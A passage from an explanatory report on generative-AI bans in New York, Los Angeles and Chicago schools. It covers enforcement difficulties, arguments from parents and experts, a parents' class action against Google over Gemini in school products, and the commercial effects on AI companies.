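In Chicago, the parent group Illinois Families for Public Schools asked school board candidates to pledge a three-year moratorium on generative AI. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reports that 23 of the 45 candidates had signed by 1 September. Unlike the other two bans, the pledge covers teachers as well as pupils. It also commits signers to hiring a chief privacy officer, limiting screen time and ending the collection of biometric data, such as the voice recordings that some reading software makes.

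The pledge specifically mentions the district's plan to give high school students Gemini, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates*.

Chicago elected its new board on 3 November, but a month later the district had not announced a moratorium. Hilario Dominguez, a candidate for board president who had signed the pledge, lost to Jessica Biggs. On 3 December, the district's technology chief, Ed Wagner, told a board committee that his office would spend the next week testing a filter for the AI summaries in Google Search and then install it across the district. He said the district had also begun talking to other search companies (Kelleher, 2026, *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*).

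Robert Carroll, who chairs the New York State Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, has introduced a bill similar to the city's policy. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, told Axios in September that several states were considering strong rules. Ohio requires districts to have an AI policy but doesn't require them to ban anything.

In August the federal Education Department warned schools not to confuse education technology with consumer technology, but said that limiting devices was a local decision. Candidates from both parties backed limits on AI and screen time before the November midterms, and neither party had claimed the issue as its own, according to *The fight over screens in schools has no political home — yet* (Altavena, 2026). Bills to set such limits therefore have a chance in states run by either party.

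### Why a ban is hard to enforce

Los Angeles enforces its ban with Lightspeed, filtering software that blocks any website or app in its "AI tool" category. This works well for ChatGPT, which has its own address, but badly for AI built into products the school wants to keep. For example, Google's AI summary appears on the same page as the ordinary search results, so blocking that page also blocks the search engine.

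At first, the Los Angeles school district told students not to interact with the summaries. But students can't easily "unsee" an answer at the top of the page, as Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. The district later disabled the summaries on its own devices.

Canva and PowerPoint use generative AI to suggest layouts and pictures. Some programs that translate text or read it aloud also use generative AI, and predictive text in email may now use it too. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that districts announcing a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem. He expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which nobody is sure whether the policy covers a feature.

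Personal devices are a bigger gap. Suppose a ninth grader in Los Angeles has to write an essay about the French Revolution. ChatGPT won't open on her school Chromebook, or on her own laptop if she signs in to her district profile. It will open on that laptop if she uses a personal profile, and the district has no rule against using it for the essay. New York's statewide ban on personal phones during the school day closes part of this gap in class but doesn't affect homework.

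Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group called Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, says it is "a lazy argument" that AI is everywhere, so schools shouldn't try to ban it. Even a partial ban stops teachers from assigning work that requires a chatbot and keeps young children from first encountering one in class. It doesn't let teachers verify that an essay written at home is the pupil's own.

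### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the bans worry most about what children miss when AI does their schoolwork. New York City's school system argues that generative AI makes it easier for students to skip necessary thinking, and that it can interfere with human contact and hands-on learning in the early grades. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely. The comparison supports waiting but also implies that teenagers should learn to use AI, which the city's high schools plan to teach.

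State senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle school teacher, argued for acting before the evidence is complete, saying officials had taken too long to respond to smartphones and social media. A third grader who goes a year without Gemini loses little if the tool turns out to be useful, because the child can learn it later, but any harm it does to reading or reasoning may be harder to repair.

Parents also object that nobody consulted them. Nicki Petrossi, a mother who co-founded the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios that one parent had called today's children "the guinea pig generation". She said another parent's five-year-old still believed in the Tooth Fairy, and the school wanted the child to interact with chatbots. In Chicago, Cassie Creswell, who heads Illinois Families for Public Schools, argues that the risks of AI "are absolutely outweighing the benefits right now" and that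 children can learn everything they need with little technology.

Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools and now leads the Aspen Institute's education programme, thinks sweeping bans could remove useful tools. She told Axios that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English. "We shouldn't throw that out," she said. She did not condemn any particular policy, and said it was too early to judge how good the policies are.

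New York's exceptions address much of Jackson's objection. The objection applies more strongly to the Los Angeles ban and to the Chicago pledge, because the pledge would also stop teachers from using AI to adapt a worksheet for a pupil who is new to English. Some Chicago candidates and district officials said the pledge would deny educators useful tools and make it harder to teach students to use AI thoughtfully.

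A ban may also affect richer and poorer pupils differently. Pew found that teenagers in better-off households are more likely to use ChatGPT. Their parents can also more easily pay for a better version or watch how they use it. A school account gives every pupil the same assistant, but this is an advantage only if the assistant helps them learn. If unsupervised chatbots mostly let students avoid practice, as in the Turkish trial, the pupils with the most access at home may be the ones who are harmed.

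The argument that AI in school prepares students for work is stronger for older students than for younger ones. A twelfth grader may need AI skills next summer, while a New York fourth grader will finish high school in about 2035 and will probably work with very different assistants. New York's two required lessons on AI total only 90 minutes. Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC, supported the city's approach but wanted high school students to have more than an hour a week with AI tools for career preparation.

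Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, sees good reasons to turn off the worst features but would rather have individual schools or communities decide. Families in a district as large as New York or Los Angeles disagree about technology, so a single rule will suit some of them badly. She hopes the moratoriums will lead to ideas for safer products, but told Klein that "right now, we're just not even close."

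### The parents' class action

On 1 December 2026, eight parents seeking a nationwide ruling sued Google, its AI unit DeepMind and its parent company Alphabet in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, in Marshall. They sued for themselves and 11 children in Texas, California, Georgia, New York, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Illinois and Indiana, according to *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026). Four law firms represent them. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) describes the case as brought on behalf of American students and parents generally.

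The parents argue that Google in effect forces students to use its chatbot, Gemini, at school (Mion, 2026, *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*). They also allege that Gemini threatens the development of critical thinking and lacks adequate safeguards for sensitive content (EconoTimes, 2026, *Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products*). No court has tested these allegations.

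The complaint contains ten legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and invasion of privacy. Others fall under California's law on companion chatbots and, for the Texas students, Texas's law on deceptive trade practices. The parents also claim that Google violated their constitutional right to due process.

The parents' constitutional claim looks hard to win. They brought it under Section 1983, a civil rights law that normally applies to people acting with government authority, so they will probably have to show that Google, a private company, was acting together with public schools. Google can also respond to the companion chatbot claim by pointing out that Gemini refused romantic role-play in Common Sense Media's tests. The design claim may be stronger, because the testers also found that Guided Learning would write whole essays.

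The parents want a court order that would "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, and they are not asking for money. They list 11 alternatives in case the court won't go that far. One would keep Gemini off by default and require a parent's verifiable consent before a school could turn it on. Others would let schools turn the AI in Search on or off and stop Google from making access to Search conditional on accepting AI.

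Removing Gemini altogether would also take it from districts that want it, such as those in Utah's statewide programme. Requiring parental consent would leave the choice to each family, but it could still cut Gemini's use sharply because many parents never return a form.

Google responded that its school products exist to help pupils learn in class, not to keep them on screens longer, ABC News reported. The company added that schools can set digital curfews. It could also argue that its planned default already gives the parents part of what they want. The parents say that change is not enough, because AI is built so deeply into Chromebooks, Chrome, Search and Classroom that schools can't reliably switch it off. The filters in Los Angeles and Chicago could help either side, because they show that a district can remove some of the AI but that doing so takes a lot of work.

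### Which companies the bans hurt

Google loses the most from a block on student use because only Gemini is available to younger children through school accounts, but the direct loss is small. According to the complaint, 35 million American children use Google's products for school. The two bans cover a group of pupils equal to less than 3% of that number, and some of them had no access to Gemini anyway. A bigger danger for Google is that other districts will copy New York and Los Angeles.

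Microsoft loses less because Copilot was already closed to children under 13, so New York's ban on younger pupils shuts it out of little more than eighth grade. It also loses a chance to reach high school students in both cities. The company has been trying to reassure families, and on 2 December it published a plain-language guide for parents on how schools use its AI, Keierleber reported.

OpenAI might even gain from school bans, because its teen product runs on personal accounts. A ban removes Gemini from the classroom but leaves ChatGPT on pupils' phones. Anthropic has no users among pupils, so it would not lose any.

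Both districts still let teachers use AI, which leaves a market for Claude for Teachers, ChatGPT for Teachers, Microsoft's Teach and Google's teacher tools. In New York, however, the city has to approve a tool before teachers can use it. This favours companies willing to deal with the district and works against signing up teachers individually, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude for Teachers. A moratorium like the one in the Chicago pledge would close this market too, so it would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI far more than the existing bans do.

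New York's pilots also give smaller firms a place in high schools that the large companies don't have. Some of these firms may pay a large company for the underlying model, as MagicSchool does, but students would get used to Quill or Brisk Teaching instead of Gemini.

### When the year ends

New York's Technology in Schools Coalition, a group of students, parents, educators, officials and other experts, will deliver its recommendations in April 2027. The Los Angeles committee has its last scheduled meeting on 7 April. Kelly Gonez, who chairs it, told Dale that she didn't necessarily expect the pause to last forever.

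Neither group is likely to have much new evidence by then. New York plans only a limited evaluation of its pilots, which involve high school students and none of the four main assistants. The city's younger pupils will spend the year without generative AI at school, so the city can't learn from them whether a well-supervised version would have helped. The coalition will have to rely on research from elsewhere, and there is very little on elementary school children.

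Once Google's planned default takes effect, Gemini will stay unavailable to pupils even if the bans expire, unless an administrator turns it on. In Los Angeles, the district would also have to lift its filter.

If New York ends its ban after one year, a child who was in fifth grade during the ban could start using Gemini at school in sixth. If the city makes the ban permanent, Google will have to wait until that child reaches high school, and by then the child may have been using ChatGPT on a phone for years.
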